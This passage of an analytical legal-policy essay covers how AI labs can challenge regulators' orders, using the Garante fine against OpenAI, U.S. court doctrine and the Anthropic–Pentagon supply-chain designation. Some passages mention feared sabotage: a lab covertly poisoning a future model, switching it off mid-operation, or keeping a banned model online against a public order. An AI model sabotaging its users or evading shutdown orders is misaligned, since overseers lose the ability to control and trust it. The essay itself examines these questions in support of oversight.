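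So far this resembles the Fable 5 case, in which an urgent order also came without a full hearing. But the Garante acted under a general data protection law, and within two weeks it issued a formal decision that set out what OpenAI had to do.

In January 2024 the Garante formally accused OpenAI of breaking the European Union's data protection regulation, and that November it fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the alleged violations included training on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, failing to check users' ages and failing to report the breach. OpenAI had also allegedly never carried out the campaign it was supposed to run in 2023, a measure that had helped bring ChatGPT back. Anthropic faces a similar risk, since Commerce reserved the right to bring back its controls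 if the company breaks its commitments.

OpenAI challenged the fine in court on ten grounds. In March 2025 a judge suspended it on condition that the company guarantee the full amount through a bank or insurer. This let OpenAI contest the fine without paying first, while ensuring the state could still collect. The information campaign was automatically put on hold when OpenAI filed its case. ChatGPT stayed available to Italians throughout.

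On March 18, 2026, the court annulled the whole decision on the first of the ten grounds. European rules give a company with an establishment in the EU a single lead regulator for cross-border data processing. The Irish authority had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, while the Italian proceedings were under way, so the judge held that the Garante should have sent the case to Ireland. The Garante argued that it could keep jurisdiction over violations that had ended before the recognition. The judge replied that a court would then have to decide what kind of violation had occurred before knowing which regulator could punish it.

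The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI broke the law when it launched ChatGPT, and perhaps nobody will. *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that the Irish authority has any power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If it has none, a company under investigation in several countries could open an office in one of them shortly before a decision and end every pending case.

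OpenAI was entitled to sue, and it broke no order by doing so. But the result is less attractive as a model for Anthropic than it looks. A win on jurisdiction in June would have put Fable 5 back online without any finding about its safeguards, while the talks at least produced a joint examination of those safeguards.

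## Challenging an order in court

A company that sues over an order brings the dispute before a judge who, unlike the company and the agency, has no stake in it. In the United States, the company usually has to obey the order until the judge decides, which can take months. The judge may also never rule on the issue the company cares about most.

### Who may sue, and when

To challenge an order in federal court, a company must have standing, which means that the order injures it, the agency caused the injury, and a ruling could fix it. The recipient of an oversight order nearly always has standing. In the D.C. Circuit's *General Electric Company v. Lisa Perez Jackson* (2010), the judges found that General Electric easily had standing because the Environmental Protection Agency had sent it at least 68 orders to clean up hazardous waste.

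Timing is a bigger obstacle, because courts normally review an agency's decision only once it is final, meaning the agency has finished deciding and the decision has legal consequences. When officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its models on June 12, there was probably nothing final to challenge. The letter that arrived that evening was more open to challenge because it took effect at once and threatened penalties. An official who makes demands by phone can therefore keep a dispute out of court for as long as companies comply.

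Congress can also postpone review, as it did for GE's clean-up orders, or remove most of it, as it did for export controls.

### What judges examine

A judge reviewing an agency's order usually reads the evidence the agency had when it acted, rather than holding a trial, and decides whether a reasonable official could have issued the order on that basis. Larkfield would have a poor case if it argued only that Heron's safeguards were good enough, but a good one if it had shown the agency that the nerve-agent transcripts came from another company's model and the agency had no answer.

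Judges are less forgiving about procedure. If a statute requires a hearing and the agency skips it, a court may overturn the order even if the evidence for it is good. Judges are least forgiving when an agency exceeds its legal power. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute allows instead of deferring to the agency's reading. Larkfield would therefore have an excellent chance of defeating an order to stop training if the agency issued it under a law that covers only public release.

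A judge can review one part of an order afresh and defer to the agency on another. When the EPA orders a company to clean up a site, the judge decides afresh whether the company is legally responsible for the waste, but will overturn the agency's choice of clean-up method only if it was arbitrary and capricious or otherwise unlawful.

Winning can also achieve less than a company hopes. If the agency's reasons were poor, the judge will often send the matter back, and the agency can issue the same order again with better reasons.

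An order is harder to challenge when it involves national security. Judges are reluctant to second-guess officials' predictions about foreign threats, and the government can sometimes show its evidence to the judge alone. When Yahoo challenged surveillance orders in 2008, its lawyers held security clearances and asked for a copy of the secret evidence redacted to the level of those clearances. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which mostly sits in secret, did not make the government provide one. A lab that can't see the evidence has a better chance of disputing the government's legal power to issue the order than disputing the facts, because it can read the statute. Even then the result is hard to predict. Federal judges disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

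### Obeying while the judge decides

Filing a lawsuit doesn't normally suspend an order. For that the company needs a stay, and the test comes from *Nken v. Holder*, a 2009 Supreme Court decision available on FindLaw. Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon, wanted to remain in the United States while a court reviewed his case against deportation. The Court told judges to ask four questions:

1. Has the applicant made a strong showing that he is likely to win?
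2. Will he suffer irreparable harm without a stay?
3. Would a stay substantially injure the other parties?
4. Where does the public interest lie?

When a court decides whether to stay an order, the applicant's likelihood of winning and the risk of irreparable harm without a stay matter most, and a mere possibility of either isn't enough. The other two factors, harm to the opposing party and the public interest, merge when the opponent is the government. Even an applicant who faces irreparable harm has no right to a stay, because the judge has discretion over whether to grant one.

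The Court held that deportation isn't automatically irreparable, since someone who wins from abroad can come back. A judge could say much the same about a model that Larkfield has taken offline. Lost revenue doesn't usually count as irreparable either, unless it threatens to destroy the business, which is presumably why Legion LegalTech called the harm it suffered in June "existential". But handing over users' conversations can't be undone. So, other things being equal, it is easier to justify suspending an order to act than an order to stop. The earlier threshold for disobedience is likewise lower for orders to act.

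A lab should hesitate to ask for a stay of an order to stop, even if it might get one. A judge who has had the case for three days may know less about Heron than the agency does. If Larkfield is wrong, the stay will have kept a dangerous model online.

### Defying a judge and defying an agency

Until a court grants a stay or lifts its order, a company that disobeys takes a large legal risk. Under the collateral bar rule, people who disobey a court's injunction usually can't defend themselves by showing that the injunction was invalid.

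The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967). On the night of April 10, 1963, an Alabama judge who had heard only from the city banned civil rights protesters from parading without a permit. The protesters had good reason to think they would never get one. When their representative asked for one a week earlier, the city's public safety commissioner, Eugene "Bull" Connor, replied, "I will picket you over to the City Jail." Eight Black ministers, including Martin Luther King Jr., went ahead with marches on Good Friday and Easter Sunday. The day after Easter, the protesters asked the judge to lift the ban. He held the ministers in contempt and sentenced each to five days in jail and a $50 fine.

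The Supreme Court upheld the sentences by five votes to four. Two years later it struck down the ordinance behind the injunction, according to the encyclopedia entry *Walker v. Birmingham 388 U.S. 307 (1967)*, but being right about the ordinance didn't help the ministers. The majority reasoned that "no man can be judge in his own case", and that the ministers had two days to ask the judge to lift or narrow the ban. The majority suggested it might allow exceptions if an injunction is "transparently invalid", or if people challenge it in time and the courts delay or frustrate the challenge.

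Chief Justice Earl Warren dissented. People who break a statute to test it may argue in court that it is unconstitutional, and Warren thought this showed no disrespect for law if they accepted the penalty when they lost. He objected that a city could now remove this defense by copying an unconstitutional ordinance into an injunction. The dissent seems right on the facts of Birmingham. But the majority pointed out that federal judges had applied the same rule to John Kasper, a segregationist who told a crowd in Tennessee that a court order protecting Black pupils didn't mean anything. Kasper was as sure of himself as the ministers were, so if people could defy judges first and argue later, he would have had the same reason to do it.

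Ignoring an agency's order, unlike ignoring a court's, isn't contempt of court. The agency usually has to ask a judge to enforce the order or punish the company, and the company can then argue that the order was unlawful. Once the judge orders the company to comply, the collateral bar rule applies, and the company has to seek a stay or appeal.

Refusing an agency's order is still risky, because penalties may build up from the first day and some statutes bar objections that a company doesn't raise early. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running for foreign users after the June letter, it could probably have argued in its defense that chatting with a model isn't an export, but its executives might have had to make that argument as defendants in a criminal trial.

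### Penalties that nobody dares to risk

A legislature could exploit this by making the penalties so ruinous that no company would refuse to comply. Minnesota tried this with railroad rates. Mahoney's *Young, Ex Parte 209 U.S. 123 (1908)* explains that the state wanted to deter a test case, so it made railroad officers and employees personally liable to heavy fines and imprisonment for charging too much.

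In *Ex parte Young*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that penalties severe enough to frighten people out of going to court are invalid, because they have the same effect as banning people from court. It added that nobody has a right to break a law once without penalty to test it. Later courts softened the rule, holding that the Constitution's guarantee of due process allows even enormous fines if a judge can excuse a company that had reasonable grounds to refuse to comply.

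GE relied on *Young* when it attacked the EPA's clean-up orders. Under the federal law on hazardous waste sites, the EPA can order a company to clean up a site after taking public comments. The company then has two choices:

- It can do the work, ask the EPA for its money back, and sue if the EPA refuses.
- It can decline, and wait for the EPA either to sue it or to clean the site and send it the bill.

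A company that receives an EPA order can't challenge it in court first. In 2010, a company that refused to comply risked fines of $37,500 a day for up to six years, or about $82 million in total. If the EPA did the work itself, the company also risked damages of up to three times the cost. GE said that companies therefore had no real choice but to obey before being heard.

GE filed its case in 2000 and lost in June 2010. The D.C. Circuit held that a company pays these penalties only if a judge finds that the order was proper, that the company willfully refused without sufficient cause, and that a penalty is appropriate. A company with a reasonable objection can therefore decline to comply, wait for the lawsuit, and get a hearing before spending anything on the clean-up. GE also complained that an order could immediately lower its share price and raise its borrowing costs, but the judges replied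 that the Constitution doesn't protect a company from the market's reaction.

Both sides used the same figure to argue about whether companies were really free to refuse. GE's expert had found 75 refusals among the 1,638 most recent recipients, or 4.6%. GE took the low rate as evidence that companies were afraid to refuse. The judges suggested that companies may comply because they think the orders are accurate and would survive in court. The figure can't settle this because it doesn't distinguish companies that complied out of fear from those that thought the order was sound.

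The law is settled. McGuireWoods' *If you mention extortion one more time* (2010) describes the case as the last of 30 years of major constitutional challenges to these powers, all of which failed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still objects that companies must go through costly litigation to get a hearing before a neutral decision-maker, and a comment in *Harvard Law Review*, *General Electric Co. v. Jackson* (2011), calls the orders "Reviewable Only Under Threat of Penalty".

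The critics have a point, because a company that refuses to comply gets a hearing sooner than one that cooperates. Congress doesn't have to design the law this way. In 2012 the Supreme Court let an Idaho couple immediately challenge an EPA order issued under the Clean Water Act, because that statute didn't forbid it.

The clean-up rules would be an especially bad model for AI. If GE declines to clean up a site, the EPA can do the work and bill the company. The agency can't easily take Heron offline itself, so if Larkfield declines to do it, the public remains at risk until a judge acts. When an agency orders a lab to stop, it would be better to require the lab to obey immediately and let it challenge the order in court right away.

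GE's lawsuit was also unusually ambitious. In *General Electric Co. v. Browner* (2009), the trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called it a "broad constitutional attack" on a significant federal program. GE had little alternative, because Congress had blocked early challenges to individual orders. But a lab that wants oversight to succeed should challenge the order rather than the agency's power whenever the law allows.

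### Yahoo's secret case

Yahoo refused to comply with surveillance directives it received in 2007, then later complied under threat of fines. It had refused mainly because it thought the directives violated its customers' constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The Protect America Act of 2007 let the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence direct a company to help monitor people they reasonably believed to be abroad. Because the directives came from these officials rather than a judge, the government had to ask the surveillance court to enforce them.

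The government argued that Yahoo had no standing to raise its customers' rights. The customers didn't know about the surveillance, so if the government had won this point, almost nobody could have challenged it. Yahoo won the point in both the surveillance court and its court of appeal. ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014) adds that Congress later wrote this kind of standing into law. (ZwillGen's lawyers represented Yahoo, and they say this victory alone made the fight worthwhile.)

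Yahoo lost on everything else. On April 25, 2008, the court held that the directives were lawful and ordered Yahoo to comply. Yahoo's lawyers couldn't read the decision until April 29, and they weren't allowed to take notes. They got a copy only on May 5, and the government demanded an answer that same day. Yahoo instead appealed and asked for a stay.

The government then asked the court to hold Yahoo in contempt and fine it at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week until it complied. ZwillGen calculated that the fines would have come to more than $25 million in the first month and more than $400 million in the second. *Ex parte Young* would have been little help, because a court had already heard Yahoo and ruled against it. In a declaration that Yahoo couldn't see, Michael McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, also told the court that a stay "could cause great harm to the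 United States".

The court refused the stay, and Yahoo began to comply under threat of contempt, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. On August 22 the appeal court upheld the directives. The U.S. Department of Justice explains that the judges relied partly on the government's safeguards, which included procedures for choosing targets and for limiting what it kept about Americans. Yahoo had little chance to test how well these safeguards worked. The government had assured the judges that it kept no database of information incidentally collected about Americans who weren't targets. Yahoo couldn't fully challenge this claim because it couldn't see the secret evidence or demand documents.

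The Intercept (2014), citing the Washington Post, reports that the government used the decision against the company to press other companies to comply. A lab that brings a weak test case can give its regulator a precedent to use against the whole industry.

The public learned much of this only years later. After Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance, Yahoo asked the court to unseal the case, and in September 2014 it released more than 1,500 pages. In 2016, Yahoo said the documents showed the importance of reforms such as a "special advocate" in the surveillance court, which Congress had since added. That reform addresses the most worrying feature of Yahoo's case, that the judges heard important evidence from only one side.

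### Apple's locked phone

On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help the FBI get into the work iPhone of Syed Rizwan Farook, who with his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had recovered the phone but couldn't safely guess the passcode, because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong attempts. Pym issued the order the same day the government requested it, before hearing from Apple. It required Apple to disable the erasing feature and let the FBI make unlimited guesses, which could mean writing new software.

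The order also invited Apple to apply for relief if it thought the work would be unreasonably burdensome. Apple announced that it would oppose the order, and on February 25 it asked Judge Pym to vacate it. Apple did not write the software in the meantime. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), prosecutors accused the company of repudiating the order to protect its brand. They said they didn't legally need a second order but had filed the motion to give Apple the "due process and adversarial testing it seeks".

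Apple was therefore in a much better position than the Birmingham ministers, who marched before asking the judge to lift the ban. Apple challenged the order through a route the order itself offered, and Judge Pym had scheduled a hearing for March 22. If she had ruled against Apple and no court had granted a stay, Apple would have had to choose, as Yahoo did, between complying and being in contempt.

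The legal dispute was over the All Writs Act, an old and general statute that lets federal courts issue orders they need to do their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help investigators record the numbers a suspect dialed. Prosecutors said the order concerned one phone, that its owner (Farook's employer, the county) had agreed to the search, and that Apple could keep possession of the software. Apple replied that the act did not let the government "conscript and commandeer" a company, as MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016) reported. Apple also warned that other prosecutors would soon want similar orders. "Once the floodgates open, they cannot be closed," it said, as quoted in ABA Journal's *Apple moves to vacate court order*.

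No court decided who was right. The prosecutors had told Judge Pym that neither they nor Apple knew another way to get the data. On March 21, the day before the hearing, they asked to postpone it because an outside party might be able to unlock the phone. A week later they reported that they had the data, and on March 29 Judge Pym vacated her order, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*.

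This is a good argument for letting a company wait before it obeys an order to act. If Apple had complied in February, it would have built a tool to defeat its own security, and the government turned out not to need one. But waiting also left the FBI for almost six weeks without evidence it considered important to a mass murder investigation, and nobody could know in advance that the contents of the phone would be just as useful later.

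Apple may have cared about both privacy and sales, as prosecutors suspected, and a lab that defends its model will often have similarly mixed motives. A judge can rule without examining those motives, because they don't affect whether the All Writs Act allows an order.

### Does suing support oversight or wear it down?

A company that sues and promises to obey the ruling accepts that the court will decide whether the order stands. That addresses much of the worry about labs judging their own models. The ruling can also help the agency, since later orders are harder to ignore once a court has upheld one, and officials learn what they need to fix if the court strikes the order down.

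A court case may end without settling whether the order was right. OpenAI won in Rome because the Italian regulator should have sent the case to Ireland, and Apple's case ended before anyone ruled on the order. So a lab that wins in court shouldn't tell the public that the judge found its model safe unless the judge did. Judges also know little about AI, which is one reason to prefer specialist appeal bodies for technical disputes.

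A more serious objection is that rich companies can use litigation to exhaust a regulator. A frontier lab can afford more lawyers than a new agency, so it can contest every order and appeal every loss until officials stop issuing orders they don't have the staff to defend. Litigation can deter officials even if the company doesn't win. The American nursing home inspectors who hesitated to close a dangerous home did so because another home's lawyer had treated them harshly.

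GE's case gives this objection less support than one might expect. GE fought the EPA for ten years and, by its own account, received new clean-up orders during the case. But the EPA is a large agency, and Congress had barred most court challenges to these orders until the company had done the work or the agency had sued. A new AI regulator might have neither advantage. Famous court cases are also a biased sample, because they leave out the orders that agencies dropped for fear of a lawsuit.

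Delay is one of the main ways to abuse a lawsuit, and complying with the order during the case removes the incentive for it. If Larkfield has taken Heron offline, it loses money every week the case lasts. But if it has a stay, or refuses to comply while it sues, delay may work in its favor. A lab in that position should ask for the fastest schedule the court will allow and drop its weaker arguments, even if its lawyers would rather keep them.

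A lawsuit doesn't have to be hostile. In January 2014, after a district judge issued an opinion on the bulk collection of phone records, a company ordered to produce such records asked the surveillance court to "vacate, modify, or reaffirm" the order, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A lab that doubts an order's legality could make the same request without insisting that the agency is wrong.

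## Refusing a demand on principle: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. No law required the company to agree, since the Pentagon was a customer asking for new contract terms. Lawful refusal is a separate category because the company breaks no rule and doesn't need a court to release it from an obligation. But the Pentagon, unlike most customers, could blacklist a supplier that refused, and it blacklisted Anthropic the next day.

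### The contract dispute

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the largely undisputed history in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The military's terms of use were looser than the public's, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

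That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic must now remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to early March, Amodei exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions on its own, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

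Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors and none of them would ever have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency from working with the company. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the second implied that the Pentagon needed a model the first treated as too risky to use.

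Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

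On March 3 Hegseth made the designation formal under two laws:

- Section 3252 of Title 10, the older law, covers the Pentagon's national security systems.
- Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines supply-chain risk more broadly. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under this law in the D.C. Circuit.

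Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on March 9. On March 4, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying, "I think we are very close here."

### Was this oversight?

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon mostly didn't involve an oversight order. Such an order is binding, and Anthropic was free to decline the "all lawful uses" clause. The president's directive bound federal agencies, and the designations restricted what the Pentagon and its contractors could buy. The closest thing to an order addressed to Anthropic was the president's warning to "be helpful" during the phase-out or face civil and criminal consequences, and the company had already offered that help. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, Anthropic would have faced a real order to act, and refusing it would have been disobedience unless a court found that the law doesn't let the government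 remove a supplier's terms of use.

The dispute also differed in purpose from AI oversight, which normally means that a public authority limits what a company may do with a dangerous product. Here the company was limiting the government's use of the product. A lab can consistently want the government to have the power to block its models and still decline to sell it a model for mass surveillance.

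The designations are harder to classify because the answer depends largely on whether officials feared sabotage or wanted to punish Anthropic. Checking suppliers for sabotage is a form of oversight, and if the Pentagon's testers had found a hidden off-switch in Claude, excluding the company would have been a sensible use of either law.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

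The most important was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. Much of the evidence came from officials' own words. Hegseth had complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press.

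The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin held that the government hadn't proved this. The Pentagon had worked under the restrictions for two years without calling Anthropic a risk, and officials kept seeking the company's help after the designation, including with the Mythos model.

The government's security argument also narrowed as the case went on. Michael at first told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it can't, and the government didn't rebut it. Once a model is on the military's systems, the company can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. But they conceded that Claude was no riskier than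 any other "black box" AI model, so their only remaining argument was that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, because the company learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. She thought an earlier hearing could have made a difference, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. She saw no emergency that justified skipping that hearing.

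Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts and found that it did not cover openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also broken the law's procedures. Its records contained no discussion of less drastic measures. The regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic.

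Anthropic lost its claim that the president's directive violated the separation of powers. Judge Lin emphasized that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, so it could drop Anthropic for refusing its terms. Under her ruling, though, the government couldn't label the company a potential saboteur for criticizing officials in public.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case went on. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. They did agree to hear the case quickly.

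Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, a group of Catholic theologians, and many others. One outside brief supported the government. The government won by two votes to one on September 25.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and does not require a bad motive. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it has no remote off-switch. The judges replied that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and that the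 Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

The majority also thought Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. It held that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to hear from Anthropic after excluding it. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3. The majority therefore concluded that any failure to give earlier notice had done no harm.

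Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent she pointed out that "manipulate" appears in the law beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests it too means something deliberately subversive and deceptive. She didn't think Congress had meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of its restrictions. On the majority's reading, she warned, the company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

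### Weighing the two rulings

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applied? | Section 3252, on sabotage by an "adversary" | The 2018 law, on manipulation by "any person" |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes, because there was no emergency | No, because Anthropic had a chance to respond later |
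| Result | Lin set the designation aside | The exclusion stands |

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because each court applied a different statute. AEI, a think tank, had already identified this in the spring as part of the reason their preliminary rulings differed. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

The majority and Lin do disagree about motive, and each has a point. Hegseth's ultimatum, issued two days before Amodei's public statement, supports the majority because it made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted the clause. But Lin was also judging a ban across every federal agency and a boycott by every military contractor. A disputed clause in a military contract can't explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude. The refusal may have caused the exclusion from Pentagon systems,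 and anger at the publicity may have caused the rest.

Lin has the stronger argument about fair procedure. Officials gave themselves 180 days to remove Claude, so they could have used a few of those days to hear from Anthropic. Hegseth had also publicly announced that "This decision is final" before Anthropic got a hearing, so it isn't very convincing to say that the company lost nothing because it was heard later.

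Henderson's reading of the statute also seems more persuasive, because every major AI developer trains its models to decline some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, all of these developers are supply-chain risks, and the Secretary can choose which of them to exclude. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried at the hearing about unpredictable models and that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", but both descriptions also fit the models of Anthropic's competitors.

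The majority's best answer is that Anthropic had shown it disagreed with the Pentagon about how to use the model, and a military in the middle of a conflict shouldn't have to wait and see whether that disagreement affects the next version. A buyer could reasonably worry about this, but it could also buy from somebody else. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon invoked a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. The Pentagon told Lin that ordinary procurement wouldn't address cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael hadn't raised this problem in his memo and that existing rules seemed to cover it.

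The exclusion under the 2018 law is still in force. A week after Lin's final ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). He was right, because Lin had no power over the second designation.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. In the petition, Anthropic accused the majority of giving the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not ruled on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because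 it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. WIRED expected that both disputes could take years of appeals, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Should a company set limits on an elected government?

Anthropic may have been wrong to refuse, whatever the courts decide about the punishment. Hegseth wrote in his post that the president and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters choose the officials who command the military and the legislators who decide what it may do. If Congress has left a use of AI lawful, a company that forbids it by contract seems to be making public policy that nobody elected it to make. Part of the democratic argument against disobedience was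 that a few executives already have an outsized say over risks everyone shares, and a similar complaint applies here.

The complaint is stronger when the product is important and few companies make it. If the handful of leading AI developers all adopted the same restriction, they would come close to changing the rules of war. The Pentagon also had reason to fear interference in particular operations. According to Michael, Anthropic said at a meeting in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked the company's concerns to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but commanders would still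 not want to have to call a vendor for permission during a battle.

*Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) reports that Hegseth's central point was that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. That is surely right, and Anthropic accepted it when it offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Declining to sell something doesn't stop the government from getting it elsewhere, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it. Similarly, some drug companies refuse to supply their products for executions, which doesn't overrule the voters of a state that has the death penalty. But a lab that keeps a banned model online does overrule a public decision, because people can still use the model.

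In a brief, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, TPAF (2026), also argues on free-market grounds that the government was imposing unconstitutional conditions on Anthropic's conduct outside the contract in question. Companies would be less free to decline a government contract if they could lose their private customers by doing so. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, many of them afraid of what might happen if they kept working with the company.

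A company's freedom not to sell is a weaker defense of its refusal if nobody else can supply the product. If every capable developer refused, their refusals would amount to the veto Hegseth complained of. But the government could then ask Congress for the power to compel supply, or use a power it already has, and defend that decision in public. That would be more democratic than pressing each company separately to accept a clause.

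Anthropic's knowledge of Claude supports its restriction on autonomous weapons better than its restriction on surveillance. Whether a model can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian is partly a technical question, and the company that trained and tested the model should have a good idea of the answer. An aircraft maker could similarly refuse to sell a plane for a maneuver that might tear off its wings. But how many mistakes are acceptable in war is largely a military judgment, and the Pentagon can test models too. Anthropic did have a technical worry about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. But its main objection was that the law had fallen behind the technology. Its engineers have no more authority on that question than other citizens, though they may still decline to take part.

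It also helps that Anthropic had stated its limits in advance. The Pentagon accepted them for two years and then asked for different terms. A buyer that knows a supplier's limits can choose another tool before it depends on this one, but a supplier that objects during an operation may leave soldiers with no alternative. This is why the proposed phone calls were a bad idea, even if Anthropic meant them as a concession. A lab that wants to forbid some uses should put the restrictions in the contract, settle any exceptions beforehand, and keep out of individual operations.

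Finally, the refusal was expensive, which makes it more credible than an objection that protects a company's revenue. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Government lawyers pointed to reports that the company's revenue grew between April and June, but Lin's injunction had blocked most of the measures by then. The growth is therefore weak evidence of what the refusal would have cost without the injunction.

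### Why an order to act is different

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand in February and obeyed the Commerce Department's order in June. Only Commerce had sent a binding order, so the different responses need not mean that Anthropic follows the government only when it feels like it. Orders to stop and orders to act also deserve different treatment in general, because the harm from stopping can usually be reversed, while obeying an order to act may itself do the harm.

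The Pentagon's demand was more like an order to hand over data than an order to take a model offline. Signing the clause would have caused no immediate harm, but Anthropic could neither see what the military did with a deployed model nor take it back, so the contract was its last chance to set a limit. This lack of access made the two restrictions worth fighting over, and it also gave the government less reason to fear sabotage.

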